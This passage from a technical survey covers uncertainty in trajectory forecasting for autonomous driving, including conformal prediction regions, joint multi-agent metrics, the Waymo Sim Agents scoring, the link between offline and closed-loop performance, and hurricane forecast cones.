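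*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) partly defends ensembles. It reports experiments in which randomness in training changed predictions more than the choice of training sample did, so ensembles capture most of the variation that retraining would produce. This supports using them to measure how stable a forecast is, but it does not address Young's example, where retraining gives the same forecast every time and the uncertainty remains.

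The split also depends on what the model can represent. If a forecaster receives only positions and lanes, uncertainty about a driver's choice at a junction is aleatoric, and more recordings will not remove it. Adding the car's indicator lights to the input removes some of that uncertainty. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2026) points out that many settings of a large network's weights produce the same function, so uncertainty about the weights need not make the forecasts vary. *Prior and Posterior Networks* (2021), a survey of evidential methods, notes that a model's estimate of the data noise is also uncertain early in training, which makes it doubtful that total uncertainty is a clean sum of aleatoric and epistemic parts.

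Young accepts the likely objection that "reducible" only ever meant reducible in principle, by some kind of data, but argues that people still commonly assume more of the same data will reduce epistemic uncertainty. A fleet operator who sends cars back to the same streets whenever epistemic uncertainty is high makes this assumption. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into the part that more of the same data would reduce and the part that only data from somewhere else would reduce.

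## Conformal prediction: regions with a coverage guarantee

Gaussian, ensemble and evidential forecasters all estimate their own uncertainty, but with no guarantee that the estimates are correct. Conformal prediction treats any forecaster as a black box and uses its errors on held-out cases to size a region around each new forecast. If the new and held-out cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the region contains the true outcome with at least the stated probability.

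### One position and a ranked list of errors

The usual version, split conformal prediction, works as follows for a car's position 3 seconds ahead:

1. Collect $n$ recorded cases that the forecaster did not train on. They form the calibration set.
2. Give each case a score that is higher for worse forecasts, such as the distance between the predicted and the true position.
3. Choose the allowed miss rate $\delta$, sort the scores, and let $C$ be the $k$-th smallest, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$ (rounded up).
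4. For a new case, draw a circle of radius $C$ around the predicted position.

With 99 calibration cases and $\delta = 0.1$, $C$ is the 90th smallest error. If $k$ is larger than $n$, there are too few cases and the region has to be infinite.

The guarantee requires the $n$ calibration scores and the new score to be exchangeable, which means that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Cards dealt from a shuffled pack are also exchangeable, although they are not independent.

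The proof takes a few lines. Rank all $n+1$ scores from smallest to largest, and assume for simplicity that there are no ties. Because every order is equally likely, the new score has the same chance, $1/(n+1)$, of holding each rank. It is no larger than $C$ exactly when its rank is $k$ or lower. Therefore

$$P(R_{\text{new}} \le C) = \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\delta .$$

Ties can only raise this probability. The formula uses $n+1$ because the new case also takes up a rank. With ten calibration cases, the ninth smallest error covers 90% of the calibration errors, but a new error stays below it with probability only 9/11, or about 82%. The corrected rule uses the tenth smallest error to reach at least 90%.

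The proof does not depend on how good the forecaster is, but a bad forecaster gets a large $C$. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses a forecaster that assumes each vehicle keeps its speed and heading for 6 seconds. On 49,787 trajectories from nuScenes, 1,000 of them used for calibration, circles with a 90% target contained the true endpoint 90.1% of the time and had an average radius of 24 m. A circle of that radius covers about 1,800 square metres, which is too large to be much help to a planner.

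The stated probability is also an average over possible calibration sets. In the same experiment, only 55% of 1,000 calibration sets gave a coverage of 90% or more. A stricter rule, meant to reach that target for nine sets in ten, reached it for 89% of them, with a radius of 24.8 m. Coverage varies much more between small calibration sets. With nine cases and continuous scores, the chance that the actual coverage is below $x$ is $x^9$, so about 13% of calibration sets would give less than 80%.

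### From one position to a whole path

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, extended the method to paths by giving each time step an equal share of the allowed miss rate. If each of $T$ steps has a miss rate of $\delta/T$, the chance of missing at one or more steps is at most $\delta$, regardless of how the errors depend on each other. For 90% joint coverage over 50 steps, each step needs a 99.8% region. This requires at least 499 calibration cases, and with exactly 499, the radius at each step equals the largest calibration error at that step.

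The regions are wider than they need to be. Lindemann and colleagues simulated three pedestrians over 20 time steps, with 2,000 calibration cases and a 95% coverage target for the whole path. Splitting the 5% allowed for misses equally across the steps meant each step needed 99.75% coverage, so the 1,996th smallest calibration error at each step set the size of its region. The regions contained 498 of 500 test paths, or 99.6%, compared with the 95% target.

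A single score for the whole path avoids the division. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, use the largest scaled error,

$$R = \max_t \, \alpha_t \lVert y_t - \hat y_t \rVert ,$$

and apply the ordinary rule to $R$. If $R \le C$, the true position is within $C/\alpha_t$ of the forecast at every step, so one quantile covers the whole path. For 90% joint coverage, the bare minimum is nine cases, whatever the number of steps.

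The weights $\alpha_t$ matter because errors grow with the horizon. With equal weights, the late errors would nearly always determine $R$, and the region at the first step would be as wide as the region at the last. Suppose instead that the weights are 0.8 at 1 second and 0.2 at 5 seconds. A path with errors of 0.5 m and 3 m has scaled errors of 0.4 and 0.6, so its score is the larger one, 0.6. If $C$ is 0.8, the radii are 1 m and 4 m.

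Cleaveland and colleagues choose the weights by minimising the $1-\delta$ quantile of $R$. They require the weights to add up to 1, because otherwise the minimum would be reached by setting them all to zero. They fit the weights on one part of the calibration data and compute $C$ from the other. Using the same cases for both would break the guarantee, because the weights tend to give the cases they were fitted to lower scores than new cases.

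In 100 trials with simulated pedestrians and a 95% target, this method covered 95.6% of paths, compared with 99.5% for equal shares. It used only 50 of the 646 calibration paths to fit the weights. Its regions were much smaller than those from equal shares, and the reduction in size was larger for pedestrians than for the altitude of a simulated fighter jet. Cleaveland and colleagues suggest this is because the pedestrian errors had a longer tail, which makes a 99.75% quantile much larger than a 95% one.

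Copula methods choose a separate level for each step. A copula is a function that describes how several quantities depend on each other once each has been replaced by its rank. If $F_t$ is the distribution of errors at step $t$, the copula is

$$K(u_1, \dots, u_T) = P\bigl(F_1(e_1) \le u_1, \dots, F_T(e_T) \le u_T\bigr),$$

and the aim, as *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022) explains, is to find levels at which the whole path has the desired coverage. If errors at 50 steps always had the same rank, a level of 90% at each step would be enough for 90% jointly. If they were independent, each step would need $0.9^{1/50}$, or 99.79%. Equal shares of 99.8% are therefore almost exactly right for independent errors. They waste space because a car that is far from its forecast at one step is usually far from it at the next.

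In *Copula Conformal Prediction for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, Sun and Yu (2022) estimate the copula from data and prove that coverage still holds with a finite calibration set. Cleaveland and colleagues object that some methods of this kind need a lot of extra calibration data.

Even joint coverage applies only at the forecast times and not between them, as *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) points out. If those times are half a second apart, a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 m between them. The conformal correction in *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* treats each horizon separately, so its coverage does not apply to whole paths.

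### From regions to plans

A planner gets a probabilistic safety guarantee by staying outside the regions. Lindemann and colleagues require the car to keep a fixed safety distance plus the region's radius from every predicted pedestrian position. The car therefore keeps the safety distance whenever the pedestrians stay inside their regions, so it does so throughout with probability at least $1-\delta$.

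This works only if such a plan exists. In the driving simulator CARLA, Lindemann and colleagues tested a 30-second drive through a junction with four pedestrians. No plan for the whole drive could avoid the regions, so the car planned 5 seconds ahead and replanned every half second. It kept the required distance in 99 of 100 drives. The test is weaker support for the theorem than it seems, because the researchers used the smallest of the radii calculated for each look-ahead time and let the planner relax the distance rule where necessary.

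### Turning cars and the average

Like any pooled check, the guarantee applies to average coverage, so high coverage on easy cases can offset low coverage on hard ones. In the nuScenes experiment, the 90th percentile of the error was 20.2 m for vehicles going straight and 29.7 m for turning ones. When *A Unified Perspective* calibrated on straight driving and tested on turns, coverage fell to 66.9%. Calibrating on the normal mix gives a radius of 24 m, which is too small to cover 90% of turning vehicles. Moving from Boston to Singapore, by contrast, hardly changed the errors.

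Enlarging the region to allow for the change in conditions can restore coverage. Setting a somewhat stricter coverage target and adding 8 m to the resulting radius increased it from 20.3 m to 31.1 m and raised the coverage of turning vehicles to 91.8%. But this requires knowing in advance how much larger the errors may become.

Another repair is to calibrate each kind of situation separately. The proof then applies to any group whose cases are exchangeable. In *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees*, Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this with Sun and Yu's copula method on nuPlan, a large driving dataset, for forecasts up to 8 seconds ahead. They measured errors along and across the lane instead of on a fixed grid. The table shows their results for a 90% target.

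| Scenario | Joint coverage | Average area |
|---|---|---|
| Lane change | 88.3% | 233 m² |
| Intersection | 91.6% | 691 m² |
| Pickup and drop-off areas | 92.8% | 118 m² |
| Normal driving | 96.9% | 96 m² |

Shu and colleagues call the third group "roundabout", but they built it from recordings tagged as pickup and drop-off areas. At intersections, the prediction region has the same area as a square with 26 m sides, which is often most of the intersection. Raising the coverage target to 95% nearly doubled the region's area, to 1,313 m².

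Coverage is also counted leniently, because the forecaster returns several paths and a case counts as covered if the true path stays close to any one of them. There is no way to tell in advance which one that will be, so a planner would have to avoid the regions around all of them, but the reported area is an average over the paths. The car's software must also identify which group a case belongs to. Some of the tags describe manoeuvres, such as "starting left turn", which the software can identify for its own car but not for another driver.

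Shu and colleagues use the widths of the regions to calculate how long a forecast stays reliable enough to use. For an 80% target and their chosen risk limit, this was 3.9 seconds in normal driving and 1.1 seconds at intersections.

### Circles around one path

A circle is a poor shape for the region when there are several modes. At the T-junction from the first section, a car ends up 10 m to the left or right, with a standard deviation of 1 m. If the forecaster always predicts the left, the true position is about 20 m from the prediction in half of all cases, so a 90% interval has to extend 20.8 m either way and is nearly 42 m long. If the score is instead the distance to the closer of two predicted modes, the region becomes two intervals of 3.3 m each, with the same coverage.

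*Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) tests such unions on paths with 24 coordinates. A single box and a union of regions, one for each mode, both reached about 90% coverage. On Argoverse 2, the union's volume was smaller by 16.3 orders of magnitude, equivalent to being roughly five times narrower in each of the 24 dimensions. On one of five pedestrian scenes, a union built from an ordinary mixture network was smaller than the paper's own union.

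A union of regions around the predicted paths works only if the forecaster predicts all the modes. If it never predicts a left turn, its errors are large for cars that turn left, and those errors widen the regions around all the other paths.

### Logs that are not independent draws

Driving logs rarely meet the exchangeability condition. Ten thousand forecasts may come from only 20 drives, and forecasts from one drive share the weather, the streets and many vehicles. Forecasts from a new drive can therefore differ from the calibration forecasts more than the calibration forecasts differ from each other.

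In *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, Cherenson and Panagou (2026) handle a similar problem in teams of robots. They reduce each mission to a single score for each type of robot, so the errors within a mission may depend on each other in any way, provided the missions are independent. The score can allow a set number of failures, for example by requiring only four of five robots to stay within their limits. For cars, the equivalent would be one score per drive. The 10,000 forecasts would then count as 20 cases, which is enough for a 90% target, but a 99% target needs at least 99 cases.

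Conditions can also change over time. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, adjusts the regions after every outcome. Let $\delta_t$ be the miss rate currently used to set the region, and let $m_t$ be 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. The update is

$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \gamma\,(\delta - m_t) ,$$

where $\gamma$ sets the speed of adjustment. With $\delta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.045, which widens the next region, and a hit raises it by 0.005. The two balance when there is one miss for every nine hits. This argument requires no exchangeability, and *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (2022) applied the idea to motion planning.

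But the balance is a long-run average, so a car whose regions failed throughout one minute in every ten would meet a 90% target. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Continuous-Time Trajectories under Random Sampling* (2026) notes that the method does not give simultaneous coverage either, and Cleaveland and colleagues consider the method's guarantee insufficient for self-driving cars. Feedback is also delayed, because the car learns whether a 5-second forecast was right only 5 seconds later.

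### CUQDS: smaller uncertainty, missing coverage

*CUQDS* (Huang, He and Miao, 2025) tests a related method on Argoverse 1, an earlier dataset from Miami and Pittsburgh. The method adds a Gaussian process to an existing forecaster to predict a standard deviation $\sigma$, and reports the interval $\hat y \pm q\sigma$. The multiplier $q$ rises while the recorded miss rate is above 10% and falls while it is below. The table shows coverage for a 90% target, including results for SPCI, a competing conformal method.

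| Forecaster | CUQDS without calibration | SPCI | CUQDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiVT | 60.3% | 70.5% | 83.2% |
| LaneGCN | 49.7% | 60.3% | 74.6% |
| LBA | 57.0% | 60.2% | 72.1% |
| LBF | 56.9% | 61.4% | 71.6% |

Calibration raised coverage for every forecaster, but none reached 90%, even though the test set had 39,472 sequences over which to adjust. The 25% reduction in uncertainty that Huang and colleagues emphasise for CUQDS is a reduction in NLL compared with SPCI. They do not report interval widths, so it is unclear whether the intervals narrowed, and since coverage rose, they may well have widened.

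Ordinary split conformal prediction covered only 40.2% of cases with LaneGCN, which is puzzling because the version with no calibration covered more. Huang and colleagues attribute their method's advantage to adapting to distribution shift. But the calibration and test data come from the same two cities, and a drop from 90% to 40% would require a very large shift. In the nuScenes experiment, calibrating on straight driving and testing on turns lowered coverage only to 67%. The low coverage could also come from a mismatch between how the method computes scores and how it counts coverage.

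### When the planner changes what others do

Lindemann and colleagues assume that the car's actions do not affect how other people move, which they consider approximately true for a car that drives conservatively. On a busy road, though, a planner given wider regions keeps a greater distance or slows down, and other road users respond. Their behaviour then differs from the behaviour in the calibration set. Binny (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, calls this an endogenous distribution shift, because the system that uses the regions causes it.

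Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, simulated an extreme case. A pedestrian walked at 0.5 m/s and added up to 1 m/s to move away from an approaching car, but the forecaster was designed to ignore this reaction. Calibration on pedestrians with no car nearby gave a radius of about 0.54 m for a 90% coverage target. Once the car was driving, coverage dropped to almost zero. The guarantee failed, but the pedestrians were not necessarily in danger, since they could leave the region by stepping away from the car.

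Recalibrating after each change of plan restored coverage only once the radius settled. In the early rounds, coverage was near zero. Each new radius was right for the old plan, but using it changed the plan, which changed the pedestrian's path.

The repair adds a margin for the pedestrian's response to the next plan. Let $r$ be the current radius, $q$ the quantile measured while using it, and $\kappa$ a bound on how many metres other agents' paths can shift for each metre of change in the radius. The next radius $r'$ must satisfy $r' \ge q + \kappa\,|r' - r|$. If $q$ is smaller than $r$, the smallest solution is

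$$r' = \frac{q + \kappa r}{1+\kappa} .$$

In a second simulation, a drone flew among five others with $r = 8$ m, $q = 1.31$ m and $\kappa = 0.6$. The next radius was therefore 3.82 m, falling to about 1 m after five rounds. For the pedestrian, the radius settled at 0.78 m, and coverage stayed at the target in every round. The other drones had learned to avoid collisions among drones like themselves, so they changed their behaviour little, and all the methods tested had no collisions. The collapse in the pedestrian case is therefore not inevitable, and its size depends on how strongly others react and how much of that reaction the forecaster leaves out.

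The method also needs a starting radius that is already safe, 1,000 runs per round in the pedestrian case, and a known $\kappa$ below 1. The proof that the radius converges requires $\kappa$ below one third, a limit the drone test exceeded. More fundamentally, the method relies on reactions changing gradually. A small difference in an approaching car's speed can decide whether a waiting driver pulls out, and the two possible trajectories are soon many metres apart. A bound that allowed for this would need a very large $\kappa$.

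Work in 2026 mostly extends this approach. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) applies it to controllers that correct a planned action to keep a system safe or stable. Cherenson and Panagou extend it to teams of robots, in which each robot's margin affects how the others move. Binny's method, which recalibrates repeatedly, improved success rates by up to 9.6% in simulations with two or three agents.

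*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) deals with changes the car can observe, such as denser traffic. The method trains a generative model to produce synthetic paths for the current density, calibrates on those paths, and widens the regions to allow for the model's errors. In a pedestrian simulator, it led to fewer safety violations than the method of Lindemann and colleagues. It does not address how people react to the car's plan.

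### Is average coverage enough for driving?

Supporters value the guarantee because it requires no assumption about the forecaster or the shape of the errors. Gaussian forecasters such as Trajectron++ have produced regions that were far too narrow, and a conformal correction on similar data would have exposed and widened them. Supporters can also argue that an average suits a fleet. If a company's cars keep meeting the same mix of situations, a limit on the average miss rate also limits the total number of misses, whichever situations they occur in.

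Coverage alone is easy to achieve. A method that returned the whole map in 90% of cases and an empty region in the rest would have exactly 90% coverage but would never help a planner. Conformal prediction also gives no assurance about any individual case, and Barber and colleagues recount a proof that no algorithm can do so without further assumptions.

High coverage is also hard to guarantee in practice. Most of these experiments aim for 90% or 95%, and a car that was wrong about one encounter in ten would need other protection. Guaranteeing a miss rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999 exchangeable calibration cases, and with only that many, the region's size depends on the single largest error. Large fleets record that many encounters, but they may not be exchangeable, because many come from the same drives and each software update can change how other drivers respond.

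The critics' case is stronger when a planner has to decide about one particular car. Conformal coverage is still a better way to check a forecaster before release than the forecaster's own stated widths, especially if the developer reports coverage separately for turns, merges and crossings. Separate reporting does not help with a situation nobody has listed. The pickup towed at an angle in Phoenix would have had no calibration group of its own, and in a pooled set it would have been one miss among thousands of ordinary cars.

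## The Waymo simulation challenge: forecasting whole traffic scenes

A forecast can be correct for every car and still be wrong about the scene. At the merge from the first section, multiplying the correct probabilities for cars A and B gives a one-in-four chance that both go and a one-in-four chance that both wait, although neither ever happens. Each car's forecast is perfectly calibrated, so no test on single cars can detect the error. The error also grows with the number of cars. In a scene with ten such merges, one car always goes and the other waits at every merge, but the product gives this outcome a probability of about one in a thousand.

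### Linking the agents

One remedy is to forecast how the agents' errors vary together. Tang, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborative Uncertainty in Multi-Agent Trajectory Forecasting*, predict a covariance matrix across all agents at each time step. Its diagonal holds each agent's own variance, and they call the entries off the diagonal collaborative uncertainty. Inverting a large matrix during training is unstable, so the network outputs the inverse directly, as $\Sigma^{-1} = LDL^\top$, where $L$ is triangular with ones on its diagonal and $D$ is diagonal with entries $d_j$. The Gaussian loss is then, up to a constant,

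$$\tfrac12 (y-\mu)^\top LDL^\top (y-\mu) - \tfrac12 \sum_j \log d_j .$$

On artificial data with three agents and a known Gaussian distribution, the full matrix cut the KL divergence between the true and predicted distributions from 6.68 to 0.40. The true covariance is unknown for real data, so Tang and colleagues measured only distance errors there. For the forecaster VectorNet on nuScenes, the final error fell from 9.79 to 9.22 m. When they removed the part of the network that lets agents influence each other, the gain shrank to 0.04 m.

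A single Gaussian still cannot represent the merge. Say the car that goes first ends up 10 m past the merge point and the other stays 10 m short of it, each with a standard deviation of 1 m. The best-fitting Gaussian has a correlation of −0.99 between the two positions, but it peaks where the cars are level. It gives a 20% chance that the cars end up within 5 m of each other along the road, even though this practically never happens.

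In *Collaborative Uncertainty Benefits Multi-Agent Multi-Modal Trajectory Forecasting*, Tang, Zhong and colleagues (2022) therefore predict a separate covariance for each of several modes. They also rank the modes by uncertainty, preferring the least uncertain. This cut the final error of VectorNet's chosen path on nuScenes by 2.62 m, but a mode with low uncertainty is not necessarily a likely one. A waiting car's position is easier to predict than a moving car's, even if waiting and going are equally probable.

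A joint mixture gives one weight $\pi_k$ to each version of the whole scene:

$$p(y^A, y^B) = \sum_k \pi_k\, p_k(y^A)\, p_k(y^B) .$$

Two components are enough for the merge, one for each order of the cars. Three unrelated merges need eight, and ten need 1,024.

Generating the scene step by step avoids listing the combinations. If $s_t$ is the position of every agent at step $t$, the forecast is

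$$p(s_1, \dots, s_T) = \prod_t p(s_t \mid s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}) .$$

The model samples a short movement for every agent, adds the result to its input and repeats. If A edges forward in one sample, B can react a moment later by holding back. *BehaviorGPT* (2024) simulates up to 128 agents this way, for 80 steps of 0.1 seconds each. The drawback is that each small error becomes part of the next input.

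### Joint displacement errors

The usual distance scores cannot detect a missing link between agents, because they pick the best path for each agent separately. Weng, Hoshino and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Metrics Matter*, compared them with joint versions on pedestrian data. Let $e_n^k$ be the average distance error of agent $n$ in the $k$-th predicted scene. The separate and joint errors for $N$ agents are

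$$\text{ADE} = \frac1N \sum_n \min_k e_n^k, \qquad \text{JADE} = \min_k \frac1N \sum_n e_n^k .$$

Suppose one predicted scene is exactly right for the first pedestrian and 2 m off for the second, and another scene has these errors reversed. The ADE is zero because it uses each pedestrian's best prediction from either scene, while the JADE is 1 m because it averages the errors within a single scene.

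With 20 predicted scenes, the joint errors were often about twice as large, and the ranking changed.

| Forecaster | ADE (rank) | JADE (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| MemoNet | 0.219 m (1) | 0.428 m (3) |
| AgentFormer | 0.233 m (2) | 0.384 m (1) |
| Y-Net | 0.257 m (3) | 0.475 m (6) |
| View Vertically | 0.267 m (4) | 0.408 m (2) |
| PECNet | 0.302 m (5) | 0.471 m (5) |
| Trajectron++ | 0.316 m (6) | 0.445 m (4) |
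| S-GAN | 0.528 m (7) | 0.589 m (7) |

Some of the increase comes from the number of people in a scene rather than from poor modelling of interaction. In the densest scenes, with 26 people on average, MemoNet's error rose from 0.244 to 0.686 m, while in scenes with one or two people it rose only from 0.410 to 0.499 m. Even a perfect forecaster would be very unlikely to get all 26 people right in any one of 20 samples. Like minADE, JADE also ignores probabilities.

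Adding the joint error to AgentFormer's training loss lowered its JADE by 7% and raised its ADE by 5%. The effect on collisions is less clear, because one collision rate fell from 6.3% to 5.4% while another rose from 14.8% to 15.9%. Weng and colleagues average one of these rates over all predicted scenes and compute the other for the scene closest to the truth, but they label them inconsistently. The rate among the real pedestrians was 0.5%.

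### 32 continuations of one recorded scene

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge tests the whole distribution of scenes. It is meant to improve the simulators in which companies test self-driving software. Replaying recorded traffic is a poor test because the recorded cars do not react to the self-driving car. They never give way to it, so they seem far more aggressive than their drivers were.

Entrants to the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge receive about one second of recorded history and simulate 32 continuations (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023). Each continuation lasts 8 seconds at ten steps a second and includes up to 128 agents. The model must update the scene at every step and simulate the self-driving car separately from the other agents, so that a developer could insert new driving software.

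Ideally, the score would be the likelihood of the recorded scene under the simulated distribution. But 128 agents over 80 steps have 20,480 coordinates in the plane, and 32 samples are far too few to estimate a density in that many dimensions. The evaluator therefore reduces each agent's path to a few features. Waymo's *Sim Agents* lists ten:

- **Motion:** speed, acceleration, turning speed and turning acceleration.
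- **Interaction:** collisions, distance to the nearest object and time to collision.
- **Map:** leaving the road, distance to the road edge and, since 2025, running a red light.

For a feature such as speed, the evaluator pools an agent's values from all 32 continuations and all time steps into one histogram $\hat p_j$. It looks up the share of simulated values in the same bin as each recorded value $f_{j,t}$ and takes the geometric mean over time. The score is a weighted average over the features:

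$$\text{score} = \sum_j w_j \exp\Bigl(\frac1T \sum_t \log \hat p_j(f_{j,t})\Bigr) .$$

In 2023 the challenge scored simulations on nine features. Collisions and leaving the road counted double, so each made up 18% of the total score. Cornelisse reports in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy* that these two now count for 25% each, while the four motion features together count for 20%.

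Even a perfect copy of the recording scores less than 1, because a car's speed varies and so falls into several bins. In 2023, the copy scored 0.722 and the best entry, MVTE, scored 0.645. MVTE and the related model MVTA were the only entries trained on their own simulated output. A forecaster trained only on recordings scored 0.575 when it replanned twice a second and 0.338 when it replanned ten times a second, because its errors fed back more often.

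Scores under the 2025 rules are not comparable with these. In *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents*, a July 2026 paper, a simulator that moves every agent at constant speed scores 0.399. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) used reinforcement learning to reduce collisions and other rule violations, and took first place in September 2025 with 0.7858. The best score on Wizwand's *Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, an unofficial tracker, is 0.7865, only 0.0007 higher. Waymo held no formal contest in 2026 but kept the leaderboard open, according to Waymo's *Challenges*.

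### Errors the score cannot detect

The interaction features do detect the worst error at the merge. If the simulator treats the cars as independent, they collide in about 8 of the 32 continuations. The likelihood of the recorded outcome, no collision, then drops from nearly 1 to about 0.75, which lowers the scene's score by 0.06.

Discarding collisions does not restore the right distribution. One 2023 entry, CAD, sampled each agent's future separately and drew again whenever agents collided. At the merge, this leaves three equally likely scenes, including one in which both cars wait, so each car goes only a third of the time instead of half. Another entry, MTR+++, took six forecasts per agent and searched for combinations in which the paths did not collide. Montali and colleagues warn that methods like these cut off the tail of the distribution, because real drivers sometimes crash.

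The metric can fail to detect any link between agents that are not close to each other. Suppose two cars travel in convoy with other traffic between them, and either both turn left or both go straight. A simulator that separates them in half of its continuations can still match every feature, because each car turns left as often as it does in reality and the object nearest to each is a different car.

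Pooling over time hides errors of timing. A car that brakes early and one that brakes late can have the same histogram of speeds, although only the first leaves room for a pedestrian. Montali and colleagues pooled over time deliberately, so that a simulated driver need not match the timing of the recorded behaviour exactly. Each feature also has its own histogram, so a car that takes bends fast and straights slowly could match the speed and turning histograms of a car that does the opposite.

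Collisions count only once per continuation. Cornelisse started with 32 copies of recorded paths, which scored 0.82, and added artificial collisions. Adding one collision to every continuation lowered the score to 0.57, but adding a collision at every time step of a single continuation hardly changed the score.

In 5,000 training scenes, Cornelisse found that 4.2% of the recorded paths contained a collision and 16.3% left the road, and attributed the collisions to labelling mistakes. A simulator that copied the recordings but never collided or left the road scored 0.72, which would have placed it 35th of 36 on the leaderboard. Higher scores may therefore come partly from reproducing mistakes in the data.

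*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports a related result. An imitation model scored 0.755 for realism, compared with 0.725 for the better of the driving policies trained mainly against copies of themselves, but it collided more often and completed fewer tasks than those policies. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) notes that the challenge evaluates only selected agents, and proposes measuring abnormal events among all moving agents. That would reveal more collisions, but it would not detect the broken convoy.

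### Do offline scores predict driving quality?

A forecaster's score on recordings matters only if it predicts how well a car drives with that forecaster. Da and colleagues found a weak relation between the two. In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested whether other drivers' reactions explain this. They connected eight forecasters to two planners, the simple RVO and the more sophisticated DESPOT, in a simulator with traffic that reacts to the car. They ran each combination through 50 scenarios and rated the driving on a combined measure of safety, speed and comfort.

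The average error on recordings from the same simulator did not predict driving quality. With DESPOT, larger errors were associated with better driving. The error measured during the drives predicted driving quality much better. Tran and colleagues report how far each factor moved the correlation between error and driving quality towards a perfect −1. Their figures imply that measuring error during the drives instead of on recordings moved the correlation from about 0 to −0.77 with RVO and from +0.65 to −0.51 with DESPOT.

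They conclude that the reactions of other traffic account for 77% and 70% of the mismatch. These percentages can't be read as strict shares, because with RVO, scoring the best of several paths instead of a single one changed the correlation by 0.70, and the two effects together exceed the whole mismatch. Each correlation is also based on only eight forecasters, too few for −0.51 to be statistically significant. The forecast error affects the car's driving, but the driving also affects the error, because a cautious car may keep the traffic around it predictable.

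Computation speed also mattered. When the simulator ran in real time, assuming constant velocity gave a driving score of 0.753, while the neural forecaster HiVT, which took 24 times as long per forecast, scored 0.616. With 30 times as much time to compute, HiVT scored 0.753 and constant velocity 0.761.

Reacting traffic cannot be the only cause, because *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) found a mismatch even with replayed traffic that ignored the car. Forecasters with up to 86% fewer parameters sometimes led to equally good or better driving. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest that it matters whether successive forecasts agree with each other and whether the planner can use several modes. Tran and colleagues had found that such agreement made little difference, but the two studies used different planners, so both findings may be right.

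Related studies of end-to-end models, which plan the car's own path from sensor data, test whether the error of that path predicts how well the model drives. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for seven models. They report a rank correlation of −0.36 between distance error and driving score, though the seven pairs of values they list give only −0.14. With so few models, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

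NAVSIM, an offline score, did far better, with a correlation of 0.90 over eight models. It rates the planned path on avoiding collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. The progress part alone had a correlation of 0.83, while the collision part had only 0.45. *iPad* (2025) compared 20 saved versions of a single model and found that versions with better offline collision scores tended to drive worse, probably because the offline test replays traffic that does not react to the car.

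Some evidence also supports offline scores. Wang and colleagues cite a Waymo study in which offline loss and driving failures fell together, following a power law, as one family of models grew. The relation did not hold between different architectures, so a developer can trust an offline score more when enlarging one model than when choosing between designs.

### Driving without an explicit forecast

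Supporters of end-to-end driving could take these results further and argue for dropping the explicit forecast. A car needs only a good plan, and most of the 128 agents in a forecast will never affect it. Training the whole system on the plan avoids modeling irrelevant agents and choosing a form for the joint distribution. Driving scores have also risen quickly. On Bench2Drive, a simulated test with reacting traffic, the end-to-end models listed by Wang and colleagues score between 42 and 89 out of 100. These models differ in many ways, so the scores don't isolate the effect of leaving out a forecast.

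Bouzidi and colleagues note that separate forecasting and planning modules remain popular because they are easier to interpret and to validate for safety. After the Tempe crash, investigators could trace the error because the software had recorded a predicted path at each moment. Without an explicit forecast, there are no stated probabilities to compare with what other drivers did. Developers who test an end-to-end model in simulation also need simulated road users that react realistically, so they need a joint traffic forecast in the simulator even if the car doesn't make one.

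## Hurricane tracks and weather maps

Like a vehicle trajectory forecast, a hurricane forecast predicts a path. It gives the position of the storm's centre at a series of future times, over five days instead of eight seconds, and its errors also grow the further ahead it looks. Meteorologists have compared such forecasts with outcomes for decades, and they developed many of the checks and scores that researchers now apply to vehicle forecasts.

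### How the cone is built

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) issues official forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific. Around each forecast track it draws a cone that shows where the storm's centre will probably go. The NHC's *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone* (2026) describes the method. Forecasters place a circle on the predicted position at 12, 24, 36, 48, 60, 72, 96 and 120 hours. They set each circle's radius so that two thirds of the NHC's track errors at that horizon over the previous five years fall within it. The cone is the area the circles sweep out along the track.

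This method is nearly split conformal prediction with an allowed miss rate of one third. The forecast errors from the past five years are the calibration set, and the human forecasters are the black-box predictor. The errors are only roughly exchangeable, because errors for the same storm tend to be correlated. Forecasters also keep improving, so circles based on old errors tend to be slightly too large.

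| Atlantic cone | 24 hours | 48 hours | 72 hours | 96 hours | 120 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 76 km | 130 km | 189 km | 280 km | 407 km |
| 2025 | 72 km | 124 km | 185 km | 263 km | 394 km |
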